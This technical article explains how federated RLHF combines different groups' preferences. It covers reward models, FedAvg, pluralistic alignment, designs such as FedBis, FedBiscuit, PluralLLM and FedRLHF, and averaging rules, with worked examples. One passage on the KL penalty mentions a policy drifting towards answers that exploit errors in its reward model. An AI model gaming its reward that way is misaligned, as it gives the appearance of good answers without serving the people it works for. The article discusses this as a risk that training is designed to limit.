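# Preference aggregation in federated RLHF: averaging, fairness-aware and adaptive rules

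## What federated RLHF is and where preferences are combined

Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback (federated RLHF) trains a language model on the preferences of several groups of people while each group keeps its own data. A group might be survey respondents from one country, or people of one age band or political leaning. The method combines the older techniques of RLHF, which turns people's judgements of a model's answers into a training signal, and federated learning, which trains one model across many data holders without pooling their records. When the groups disagree, the developer must choose a formula to combine their signals into one, and that choice shapes whose preferences the finished model follows.

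### From comparisons to a trained model

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, is a clear example of the standard RLHF pipeline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. Comparisons scale better than sample answers because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

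The pairs serve to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid q)=\sigma\big(r(q,y_w)-r(q,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

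Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gaps between scores matter. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices the same. This is harmless with one reward model, but when each group has its own, a score of 3 from one group can't be compared with a score of 3 from another until someone fixes the scale.

In the last stage the language model trains against the reward model. Researchers call the language model the policy at this point, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The objective is

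$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\,r(q,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big)\Big]$$

The first term favours answers with high scores. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training started. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied, when they might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. A larger $\beta$ also preserves more of the starting model's opinions, whatever preferences the groups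 send.

Most early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to pursue this objective. The policy answers a batch of prompts, producing a rollout (the prompts and their answers), and the reward model scores the answers. PPO then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities so that the policy changes in small steps.

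Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It uses a classification loss to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO targets the same optimum as the objective above.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same $r$ for every annotator. Liu and colleagues observe that this implicitly treats all annotators as sharing a single preference mechanism. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a specific set of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. Pooling hides disagreement between groups. Suppose one group prefers answer A to answer B in 80% of comparisons and another group does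 so in 10%. If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons from each group, the fitted reward model predicts a 45% chance that A is preferred, the same as for a single population with hardly any preference between the two.

### Training without pooling the data

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name. They worked at Google and had mobile phones in mind. A central server holds the shared model, and the participants, called clients, hold the data. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, each of them trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the results. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

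$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

In the formula, $w^{k}_{t+1}$ denotes the weights (the numbers that define the network) that client $k$ has after local training, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total across all clients.

McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit-recognition networks, each trained on 600 images. The averaged network did better than either original network when both had started from the same weights, but it did badly when they had started from different random weights. For this reason, FedAvg begins every round from a shared model.

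Weighting clients by $n_k/n$ is a decision about how much each one is represented. A client with 9,000 comparisons counts nine times as much as a client with 1,000. That seems reasonable for phones, since it treats every example alike, but when the clients are groups of people, the group that supplied the most data has the most influence.

"The data stay local" means that the raw records never leave the client, but the updates a client sends can still reveal information about them. McMahan and colleagues note that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less, but that clients must still place some trust in the server. In their example, a simple text model works from word counts, and the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Sums of many updates to a denser network are harder to exploit, though attacks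 remain possible.

### What a model should do with disagreement

The goal of pluralistic alignment is to make a model serve people whose values differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

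An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep the current access. Reasonable answers include those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence and those that a significant part of the population would accept. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and if they decide badly, the model will present a false balance.

A steerable model takes on a perspective the user or developer specifies. For example, if it is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, its answers consistently reflect that priority. Steering can lead the model to stereotype people, particularly when the perspective is a broad demographic label.

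A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If half the residents favour broad expansion, the model gives that answer half the time. For a general-purpose assistant, it is unclear who the reference population should be.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions. They offer early evidence that ordinary alignment training makes the distributional form harder to achieve. On international survey questions, the distance between the answers of Gemma 7B, a Google model, and those of Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51 after alignment training, where 0 means identical distributions. Nearly all their other comparisons showed a change in the same direction. The models are now old, and the researchers themselves called for larger tests.

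Researchers still organise the field around the three definitions in 2026, but they now demand stronger evidence. Wu and Bodhwani want the viewpoints in an Overton answer to come from people or be approved by them, so that inventing more opinions does not help a model. Steering has to bring the model closer to what the named group actually thinks, and a change in output alone does not show that it has.

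The paper's main addition is a second question, about whose preferences define success: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. An example shows why this matters. Two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model conditioned on each group swaps the two probabilities. The model's overall share is 0.5, which matches the population exactly, but its answer for each group is off by 0.6.

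RLHF can pursue any of these forms. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses it to train a single small model towards the Overton form. The federated experiments of Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, come closest to the distributional form, but with two complications. First, the model is prompted to write down the share of a "typical group" that would choose each option, without being told which group, so it gives one set of shares for every country even where countries differ. Second, the shares a model writes down can differ from how it behaves. It could write 60% yes and 40% no and still answer yes every time it is asked the question directly, and Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating the two measurements as interchangeable.

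### Four places where preferences can be combined

Federated RLHF can combine groups' preferences at four points: in model weights, in the rewards on rollouts, in policy updates, or in votes and labels. The choice of point affects the result even when the formula at each one is a plain average or a majority vote.

Combining model weights is FedAvg applied to preferences. Each group trains a copy of a network on its own data, and the server averages the copies' weights. The network can be the policy or a model that predicts preferences, such as PluralLLM, a small predictor of how a group would answer a question. If the groups' reward models are linear functions of the same features, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores. This equality is not guaranteed for deep networks, so it is hard to predict how an averaged network will balance the groups' preferences.

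Combining rewards on rollouts leaves the policy with the server. In the loop that Srewa and colleagues use, the server has the current policy answer a batch of questions and sends the rollout to every group. Each group scores the answers locally and returns only the scores. The server turns the scores for each answer into one number and runs a PPO update on it, after which the next rollout begins. In the training objective, the single reward $r(q,y)$ gives way to

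$$\mathrm{Agg}\big(r_1(q,y),\,r_2(q,y),\,\dots,\,r_N(q,y)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward from group $i$ and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is the aggregation rule. The rest of PPO stays as it was. Sorensen and colleagues describe the same structure in the language of social choice, as a jury whose members' utilities a welfare function combines. Since the server sees a separate number from each group for each answer, it can apply whatever rule it likes: take the mean, take the lowest, or weight some groups more heavily. It can also see exactly how each group scored each answer. To keep groups' scores comparable, Srewa and colleagues compute them all with the same measure of closeness between the model's shares and the group's predicted shares.

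In a third design, each group computes a policy update from its own rewards and sends it to the server. For one plain gradient step on the same rollout, averaging the updates gives the same result as averaging the rewards, because the gradient is linear in the reward. The results differ once groups take several local steps between rounds or PPO's clipping takes effect. Rules other than the mean are also harder to apply. An update is a long list of weight changes, so the server can't rank updates to find and protect the worst-off group unless the groups also send scores.

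The earliest way to combine preferences is as votes or labels, before any model has trained on them. In *APPA*, a study of an adaptive aggregation rule, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) fine-tuned their baseline model on one label per question, the most frequent response across all groups. Such a label doesn't record how much more common that response was than the others.

Where preferences are combined can greatly affect the result, as shown by the two groups that preferred answer A in 80% and 10% of comparisons. Pooling their comparisons gave a reward model that predicts a 45% preference for A. Fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the scores gives 40%, because Bradley–Terry score differences grow faster as preferences approach unanimity, so the more lopsided group has more influence on the average. A majority label taken over the pooled comparisons is B, and a model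 that learns it perfectly never chooses A.

### A running example

A case with three groups is enough to compare aggregation rules by hand. The groups answer a yes/no question, and the shares who say yes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The model gives one yes-share, $x$, to all of them. A group whose true share is $p$ returns the reward

$$1-(x-p)^2$$

which is 1 when the model matches the group exactly and falls faster the further away it is. The published experiments use other measures of distance; the square keeps the arithmetic short. The KL penalty plays no part here.

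Two scores can be enough for the server to learn a group's exact opinion, even if the group never sends its survey records. If the model outputs 0.5 and the group returns a score of 0.91, the server can work out that the group's share is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the model outputs 0.6 in a later round and the same group returns 0.84, the share must be 0.2.

| Model's yes-share $x$ | Reward from the 0.9 group | Reward from the 0.8 group | Reward from the 0.2 group |
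|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

A fair $x$ should lie between 0.2 and 0.9, since moving an outside value back into that range would raise every group's reward. Within the range, every change raises one group's reward and lowers another's. For example, raising $x$ from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the 0.8 and 0.9 groups close to a perfect match but reduces the 0.2 group's reward by more than a quarter. No value of $x$ gives all three groups the same reward. Someone who adds up the rewards may choose a different $x$ from someone who looks first at the worst-served group.

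## Choosing what the clients send

The server needs the groups' rewards to add them up or find the lowest one. In several published designs, the clients send trained weights instead of rewards, so the server has fewer aggregation rules to choose from. The designs also differ in how much work they give the clients and how much data they transfer.

### Weights of a preference model

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) have the clients train a shared model of what people prefer, called a binary selector, while the language model being aligned stays with the server. The selector is also a language model. It reads a prompt and two answers and outputs A or B.

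An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, so training on one comparison means keeping two passes through the network in memory at once. The selector reads both answers in a single pass. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes it light enough for a client's own device, though they give no timings. Some of the benefit is lost because they feed every comparison to the selector twice, once in each order, so that it can't learn to favour whichever answer comes first.

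Their basic method, FedBis, trains one selector with FedAvg, and each sampled client takes 30 training steps per round on its own comparisons. The clients use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter, so clients and server exchange only the adapter. After 500 rounds, the clients' work is done, and the server takes prompts of its own, has the language model write two or more answers to each, and uses the selector to label the better answer in every pair. It then fine-tunes the language model on these labels with DPO.

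FedBis combines clients' conflicting preferences by averaging the weights of their selectors. The resulting selector makes the same choice between two answers to a prompt whoever is asking, and the server cannot look up what a particular client would have chosen. The developer can give some clients more influence or replace the mean with a median, but all such rules act on whole networks, so the server still has no separate group scores from which to pick the lowest.

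FedBiscuit, an extension of FedBis, trains several selectors, each on clients with similar preferences. It begins with a warm-up of 50 rounds per selector. Random clients take part in each warm-up, so the selectors come out slightly different from one another. The server then groups the clients:

1. It sends every selector to every client.
2. Each client tests the selectors on comparisons that it has held back from training, and reports its average loss on each.
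3. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss for that client.
4. If one selector attracts too many clients, the server caps its cluster and moves the rest to their next-best selector. It repeats this until the cluster sizes differ by at most one. With 53 clients and three selectors, the clusters have 18, 18 and 17 members.

From then on, each client trains only its own cluster's selector, and the server regroups the clients every 50 or 100 rounds. Equal-sized clusters ensure that every selector gets enough training and that none overfits to a handful of clients. The selectors label pairs of answers by majority vote, and their number is odd to prevent ties. Wu and colleagues expect several selectors to be harder to exploit than one, since the language model would have to exploit flaws in most of them at once.

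Grouping adds to the traffic because every client must receive every selector. In the summarisation experiment described below, the version with three selectors regroups seven times, so it sends 7 × 53 × 3 = 1,113 adapters. Ordinary training takes 5,000 transfers, half in each direction, so the increase is about 22%.

Majority voting can consistently override a minority's preferences. Suppose each group in the running example has its own selector. Two of the three selectors prefer yes, so whenever the language model produces one yes and one no, the majority label favors yes. The 0.2 group's selector represents that group correctly but is outvoted every time. With three selectors and several answers to a prompt, majority labels can also be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

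Because the server holds the selectors separately, it could combine them differently, for example by averaging their probabilities or by labelling a pair only when all of them agree. FedBiscuit therefore keeps some of the information that FedBis loses by averaging, but only at the cluster level. With three equal clusters, a group that makes up less than a third of the clients has to share its selector with clients outside the group.

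Wu and colleagues tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts. The 53 clients were the individual workers who had labelled a public dataset of 92,858 comparisons, with anything from one comparison to 12,985 each. An automated judge, Auto-J, compared the trained models' summaries of 6,553 posts with summaries written by people. Before any preference training, Gemma-2B won 67.3% of these comparisons and LLaMA-2-7B won 76.8%. The results after training were as follows:

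| Selector | Language model | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 (0.5B) | Gemma-2B | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2 (0.5B) | LLaMA-2-7B | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemma (2B) | Gemma-2B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemma (2B) | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | Gemma-2B | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

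Every combination improved on the starting model, and the smallest selector gave the best result for Gemma-2B. A single selector did better than several in four of the six rows. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the labellers had met from time to time to agree on standards, which left few differences for the clusters to pick up. Another possible reason is that every version had the same 500 rounds to divide among its selectors. With three selectors, each gets a third of the training that the single FedBis selector gets, and with five, each gets a fifth.

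The question-answering experiment used 260,814 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), in which the preferred answer is the Reddit reply with more likes. Wu and colleagues divided these among 200 clients so that each had a different mix of topics. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. The rates were low even with the best source of prompts, where FedBis raised Gemma-2B's rate from 2.4% to 4.6% and FedBiscuit with three selectors raised it to 4.0%. LLaMA-2-7B's rate rose from 4.8% to 5.3% with FedBis and to 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The margins of error on these last two results are about 0.3 points each, so the case for several selectors is weak here too.

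The same experiments include a rare comparison between designs. In the baseline, clients ran DPO directly on the language model and sent back the policy's weights. On summaries this lowered Gemma-2B from 67.3% to 49.0% and left LLaMA-2-7B almost unchanged at 77.0%, well short of every result in the table. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO works best on answers resembling the model's own. FedBis meets this condition because the model writes the answers that the selector labels, while the clients' stored comparisons contain text from other sources. FedBis also had tens of thousands of extra prompts on the server, so what the clients sent doesn't explain the whole gap.

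Neither dataset contains groups with opposed preferences. The summary labellers had worked towards a consensus, and the question-answering clients differed mainly in their topics. Other AI models did all the judging, and the paper has no results for individual clients. The trained models gave better summaries and answers overall, but a client with unusual preferences might have gained nothing.

### Rewards on rollouts

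To send a reward, a group needs a way to score answers. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) train a small predictor that could do this. It estimates what share of a group would choose each answer to a survey question, given a few examples of the group's answers to other questions.

The predictor is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model but much smaller. It doesn't read text directly. A separate model, Alpaca-7B, first turns each question and answer option into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The predictor receives $m$ embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from one group together with the known shares $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and has to predict the shares for that group's remaining questions. Training maximises

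$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_{1:m},\,y_{1:m},\,x_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ denotes the predictor's weights. The design comes from an earlier centralised method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO). In PluralLLM, each group trains the predictor on its own survey data and sends only the weights, which the server combines by FedAvg.

PluralLLM averages weights, as FedBis does, but its predictor can still represent disagreement between groups. The FedBis selector takes only the prompt and the two answers as input, so it makes the same choice for everyone. The PluralLLM predictor also takes examples from the group in question, so a single set of weights can predict 90% yes for one group and 20% for another. The groups mostly share a way of inferring opinions from examples. A new group can use the predictor without training it, as long as it can supply some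 examples.

Srewa and colleagues tested this on the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, training on 60% of the groups and evaluating on the other 40%. The federated predictor scored about 4% higher than centralised GPO on alignment with the new groups' real answers, and its scores were about as even across groups. It came within 5% of its final loss after 634 rounds, while the centralised version took 1,180 passes through the data, a difference that Srewa and colleagues describe as 46% faster convergence.

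The comparison is less favourable when measured by the amount of training. Each federated round contained six local passes, so 634 rounds add up to 3,804 passes per group, more than three times the centralised number. The extra training may also explain part of the higher alignment score. Federated training did use fewer rounds, which can still matter when communication is slow.

The *PluralLLM* paper only proposes using the predictor as a reward model. In the team's later experiments on aggregation rules, a frozen predictor gives each group the predicted shares it needs to score a rollout. These shares depend on the question, not on the language model's answer, so a group can compute them once per question and reuse them.

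A thousand scores, at four bytes each, take up only 4 kilobytes per group. The rollouts sent to the clients are larger, perhaps a few megabytes for a thousand long answers. The clients don't need to train or store the language model. The main burden is coordination, because PPO can't take its next step until the scores arrive, and an absent group doesn't influence that step. Open-ended text would be harder to score than survey answers. The client would have to run a 7-billion-parameter model to embed each new answer, and there is no survey data on what share of a group would choose it.

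The server can feed the groups' scores into any rule, or train a router that decides which group's scorer to rely on for each prompt. Under any rule, the result depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose the predictor wrongly puts the 0.2 group's yes-share at 0.5. When the language model also answers 0.5, that group returns a perfect reward of 1, although its true reward is 0.91. A rule designed to protect the worst-served group would then overlook it. The risk is greatest for a group with little data or unusual answers, because FedAvg gave it little influence over the predictor.

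### Policy updates

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *FedRLHF*, move the whole of RLHF to the clients. The server sends out the current policy. Each client has the policy generate answers, collects feedback on them from its own users, takes several training steps and sends back the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta^k$. The server adds the average change to the shared policy:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta\theta^{k}_{t+1}$$

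Each client trains on the reward $R_k = R_k^0+\lambda H_k$, where $R_k^0$ comes from the task, $H_k$ is the human feedback and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. Both parts stay on the client. The aggregation formula gives all $K$ clients equal weight, and Fan and colleagues mention median-based rules and weighting by data size as alternatives.

Clients do more work in this design than in the others, because they have to generate text with the policy and train it on their own hardware. Adapters keep the messages to a manageable size. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) report about 76 megabytes per round for a typical small adapter and note that compression can reduce updates to kilobytes.

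Fan and colleagues' experiments are small. In the first, ten users of the film site MovieLens acted as clients, and the model had to predict which films each would rate at four stars or more. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds, but the model ranked films much better for some users than for others. The correlation between its ranking and the user's real ranking was 0.61 for the best-served client and 0.06, or almost none, for the worst.

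The second experiment trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, with five clients that each held about 10,000 reviews. In a single run, the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 and passed that of centralised training after roughly 1,500 samples. All five clients used the same two measures, sentiment and fluency, and differed only in how they weighted them.

Fan and colleagues also prove a convergence bound, a guarantee on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. Write $J(\theta)$ for the average reward over all clients and $\theta^*$ for the policy that maximises it. After $T$ rounds,

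$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_{\mathrm{avg}})\big]\le \frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big)+\frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K}+\frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}$$

$\theta_0$ is the starting policy and $\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average of the policies from all rounds. $L$ and $\mu$ describe the shape of the objective, $G$ is the upper limit on the size of any client's gradient (the direction and size of the change it would make to the weights), $\sigma^2$ measures sampling noise, and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible feedback value.

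Only the part divided by $T$ shrinks with more training. The part with $G^2+\sigma^2$ shrinks as more clients join, and the part with $H_{\max}$ shrinks only if human feedback is given less weight. No term measures how much the clients differ, so the guarantee can be the same for two clients that pull in the same direction as for two that pull in opposite directions, provided both pairs have the same $G$.

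The guarantee is also weakest in the setting that matters most for RLHF, where each answer gets a single reward that consists entirely of human feedback. If this reward lies between $-\lambda H_{\max}$ and $\lambda H_{\max}$, no policy can fall more than $2\lambda H_{\max}$ below the best one. When $L$ is at least twice $\mu$, as one would expect for a large network, the last part of the bound is already at least this large, so the theorem doesn't rule out any policy.

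Another theorem in *FedRLHF* bounds how much average task reward the shared policy can lose relative to the versions that clients have adapted to themselves. The bound loosens as the adapted versions move further from the shared policy. It counts only the task reward $R_k^0$, so it doesn't show how well the shared policy satisfies anyone's feedback.

Federated DPO replaces local reinforcement learning with DPO on stored comparisons, so clients don't have to generate text. Wu and colleagues tested it as their baseline. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) provides a convergence analysis with an explicit term for differences between clients.

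The running example shows why such a term belongs there. Suppose $x$ is the only weight in the model and the 0.2 group cares twice as much as the others, so that its reward is $1-2(x-0.2)^2$. The average of the three rewards is highest at $x=0.525$. If each group takes one small gradient step per round and the server averages the results, training settles at exactly that value. If each group instead trains until it reaches its own ideal, the server averages 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and gets 0.633, which no longer reflects how much more the 0.2 group cares. With five local steps of size 0.1, training settles in between, at about 0.586. This effect is called client drift. Here, the amount of local training changes whose preferences the model follows, even though the server always computes a plain average.

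Jiang's bound for the case where all $N$ clients take part in each of $R$ rounds is

$$\overline{g^2}\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta}{\eta ER}+\frac{2L\eta\zeta^2}{N}+8L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$$

Here $\overline{g^2}$ is the expected squared size of the gradient of the average DPO loss, averaged over the rounds. $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, $\eta$ is the step size, $E$ is the number of local steps per round and $\zeta^2$ is the sampling noise. The new quantity, $\kappa^2$, bounds the average squared distance between a single client's gradient and the gradient of the average loss. It can be zero if all clients have the same preferences. The penalty for disagreement doubles when clients take twice as many local steps and quadruples when the steps are twice as large. Smaller steps also reduce drift in the running example, where training with five local steps of size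 0.01 settles at about 0.53.

Jiang also states a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method, which depends on $E\kappa^2/S$, where $S$ is the number of clients in each round. This is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, which goes to zero for any fixed $\kappa^2$ if the step size shrinks suitably during training. Both results still support keeping local training short when clients disagree.

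Training can converge fully and still serve some groups poorly. Jiang's bound concerns the gradient of the average loss, which can be zero even when the groups' own gradients are large and point in different directions. At $x=0.525$ in the running example, the three groups' gradients are 0.75, 0.55 and −1.30. These sum to zero, so training has converged, but the 0.2 group would still benefit considerably from a lower $x$.

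Jiang's experiments provide little evidence about disagreement. They use DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and five clients with 120 comparisons each. Increasing the number of local steps from one to three and then six reduced the remaining error from about 0.87 to 0.10 and then 0.04. If drift had mattered, more local steps should eventually have increased the error. The step size was 0.0001, which makes the $\kappa^2$ penalty negligible, as Jiang acknowledges. The explicit constants in the theory are also derived for a much simpler type of policy than a transformer.

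Differences between clients seem to cause more trouble in practice. In *FedPDPO* (2026), Zhu, Yi and colleagues report that plain DPO degrades severely in federated training when clients' data differ, and respond by giving each client a personal adapter.

### Which rules each design allows

The running example from the previous section also shows what the server loses when it doesn't receive separate rewards. For $x=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean rewards are 0.72, 0.89 and 0.88, so the average rule scores 0.5 and 0.8 almost the same. The per-item minimum, which uses the lowest group reward for each answer, gives 0.51, 0.84 and 0.64 and clearly favours 0.5. The lowest reward comes from the 0.9 group for $x=0.2$ and from the 0.2 group for $x=0.8$, so the server has to switch between groups from one answer to the next to apply this rule.

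When clients send policy updates, the server can't protect groups on each answer, because each update combines the effects of all the answers in a client's batch. If clients also report their average reward, the server can protect groups overall by giving more weight to whichever group is doing worst. This requires only one extra number per client.

Privacy measures can narrow the choice further. Wu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the clients' weights. A weighted mean still works, but a median doesn't, because it requires the individual values.

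| Design | What each client sends | Rules the server can use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference model (FedBis) | Selector weights | Weighted mean or median of the weights, giving one compromise selector for everyone | Clients train a selector |
| Several preference models (FedBiscuit) | Selector weights and test losses | Weighted mean within each cluster; majority vote, averaging or unanimity between clusters | As for FedBis, plus sending every selector to every client at each regrouping |
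| Rewards on rollouts (PluralLLM as scorer) | One score per answer | Any rule, including the mean, the per-item minimum and weights that change during training | Every group has to score every rollout before training can continue |
| Policy updates (FedRLHF, federated DPO) | Policy weights or an adapter | Weighted mean or median of the updates; weights based on each group's average reward if clients report it; no per-item rules | Clients train the language model itself |

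## Averaging and whom it leaves out

The average rule takes the mean of the groups' rewards for an answer and trains the model on that one number:

$$\mathrm{Agg}(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,r_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i=1$$

In their federated experiments, Srewa and colleagues give each group, a country in their survey data, the same weight, $w_i=1/N$. The alternative is to weight each group by its share of the data, $w_i=n_i/n$, as FedAvg does.

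The two versions can make a model lean towards opposite answers. In the running example, the average reward is highest when the model's yes-share $x$ equals the weighted mean of the groups' own shares. With equal weights, that mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.633, so the model leans towards yes. If the 0.2 group has supplied 8,000 comparisons and the other two 1,000 each, weighting by data lowers the mean to 0.33, which shifts the model towards no.

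| Weights | Model's yes-share $x$ | Reward from the 0.9 group | Reward from the 0.8 group | Reward from the 0.2 group | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.633 | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.812 | 0.904 |
| By data size | 0.33 | 0.675 | 0.779 | 0.983 | 0.812 |

Data size is a poor stand-in for population. A small country that runs many surveys can outweigh a large one that runs few.

### The case for averaging

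With equal weights, the average rule gives the highest total reward that one model can achieve. In the running example, no other $x$ has a mean as high as 0.904. The rule is symmetric, since swapping two groups' names changes nothing. It also dampens errors. If one of three groups' scores is wrong by 0.09, the mean moves by 0.03, while the lowest score can move by 0.09.

Averages are also easier to optimise. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats averaging as the linear case, $p=1$, of a family of weighted $p$-norms, and finds that the usual derivation of a DPO-style method does not work for the non-linear ones. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, add that non-linear rules normally require retraining whenever their parameters change. They avoid this by splitting the non-linear problem into a series of linear ones. This argument is weaker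 when the server already holds every group's score for every answer and runs PPO on the result, because computing a minimum then takes no more computation than computing a mean.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also offers a philosophical argument, based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so it supports the form of the average rule but doesn't determine whether countries should count equally or in proportion to their data.

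An average doesn't show how the rewards are spread. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same mean as three rewards of 0.7. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises this objection for separate reward dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where a plain average can be the same for an answer with one terrible score and an answer with several slightly low ones. The same arithmetic applies when the rewards being averaged come from different groups of people.

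### What a point of reward is worth

Adding up rewards assumes that a point from one group is worth as much as a point from another. A group can't gain influence by adding a constant to all its scores, but doubling them doubles its influence. This is why the best $x$ was only 0.525 in the client-drift example, where the 0.2 group cared twice as much as the others.

Putting every group's scores on a common scale, for instance by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, is an obvious fix, but it can go wrong when some groups care more than others. Suppose one group scores answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.1, while a second group is nearly indifferent and scores them 0.50 and 0.52. The raw averages are 0.70 for A and 0.31 for B. After normalisation, the first group's scores are +1 and −1 and the second group's are −1 and +1, so the answers tie because the second group's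 tiny preference now counts as much as the first group's large one.

Researchers who combine several reward signals for one model have found reasons both for and against normalising them. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one of two signals had a much larger numerical scale and dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten until the researchers normalised each signal separately. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) avoids this because dividing each signal by its own standard deviation changes the signal's effective weight and can change how the answers rank. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly warns that when people have different preferences, naive normalisation can silently give some parts of the data more weight than others.

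Srewa and colleagues use one measure of distance for every group, which removes differences in numerical scale but still involves a judgement about value. A gap of 0.1 between the model's shares and a country's counts the same on every question, whether the question is about that country's own borders or a foreign film industry.

The choice of distance also affects how much an outlying group influences the result of the average rule. The best $x$ is the mean of the groups' shares under squared distance, but the median under plain distance, where the reward is $1-|x-p|$. In the running example the median is 0.8. The groups' rewards are then 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4, and the 0.2 group could move to 0.1 or 0 without changing the model's answer. The Wasserstein reward that Srewa and colleagues use for their US survey data reduces to $1-|x-p|$ on a yes/no question.

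Reward models trained on comparisons infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. A group therefore appears to have weak preferences if its members answer carelessly or are evenly split between two strongly held views.

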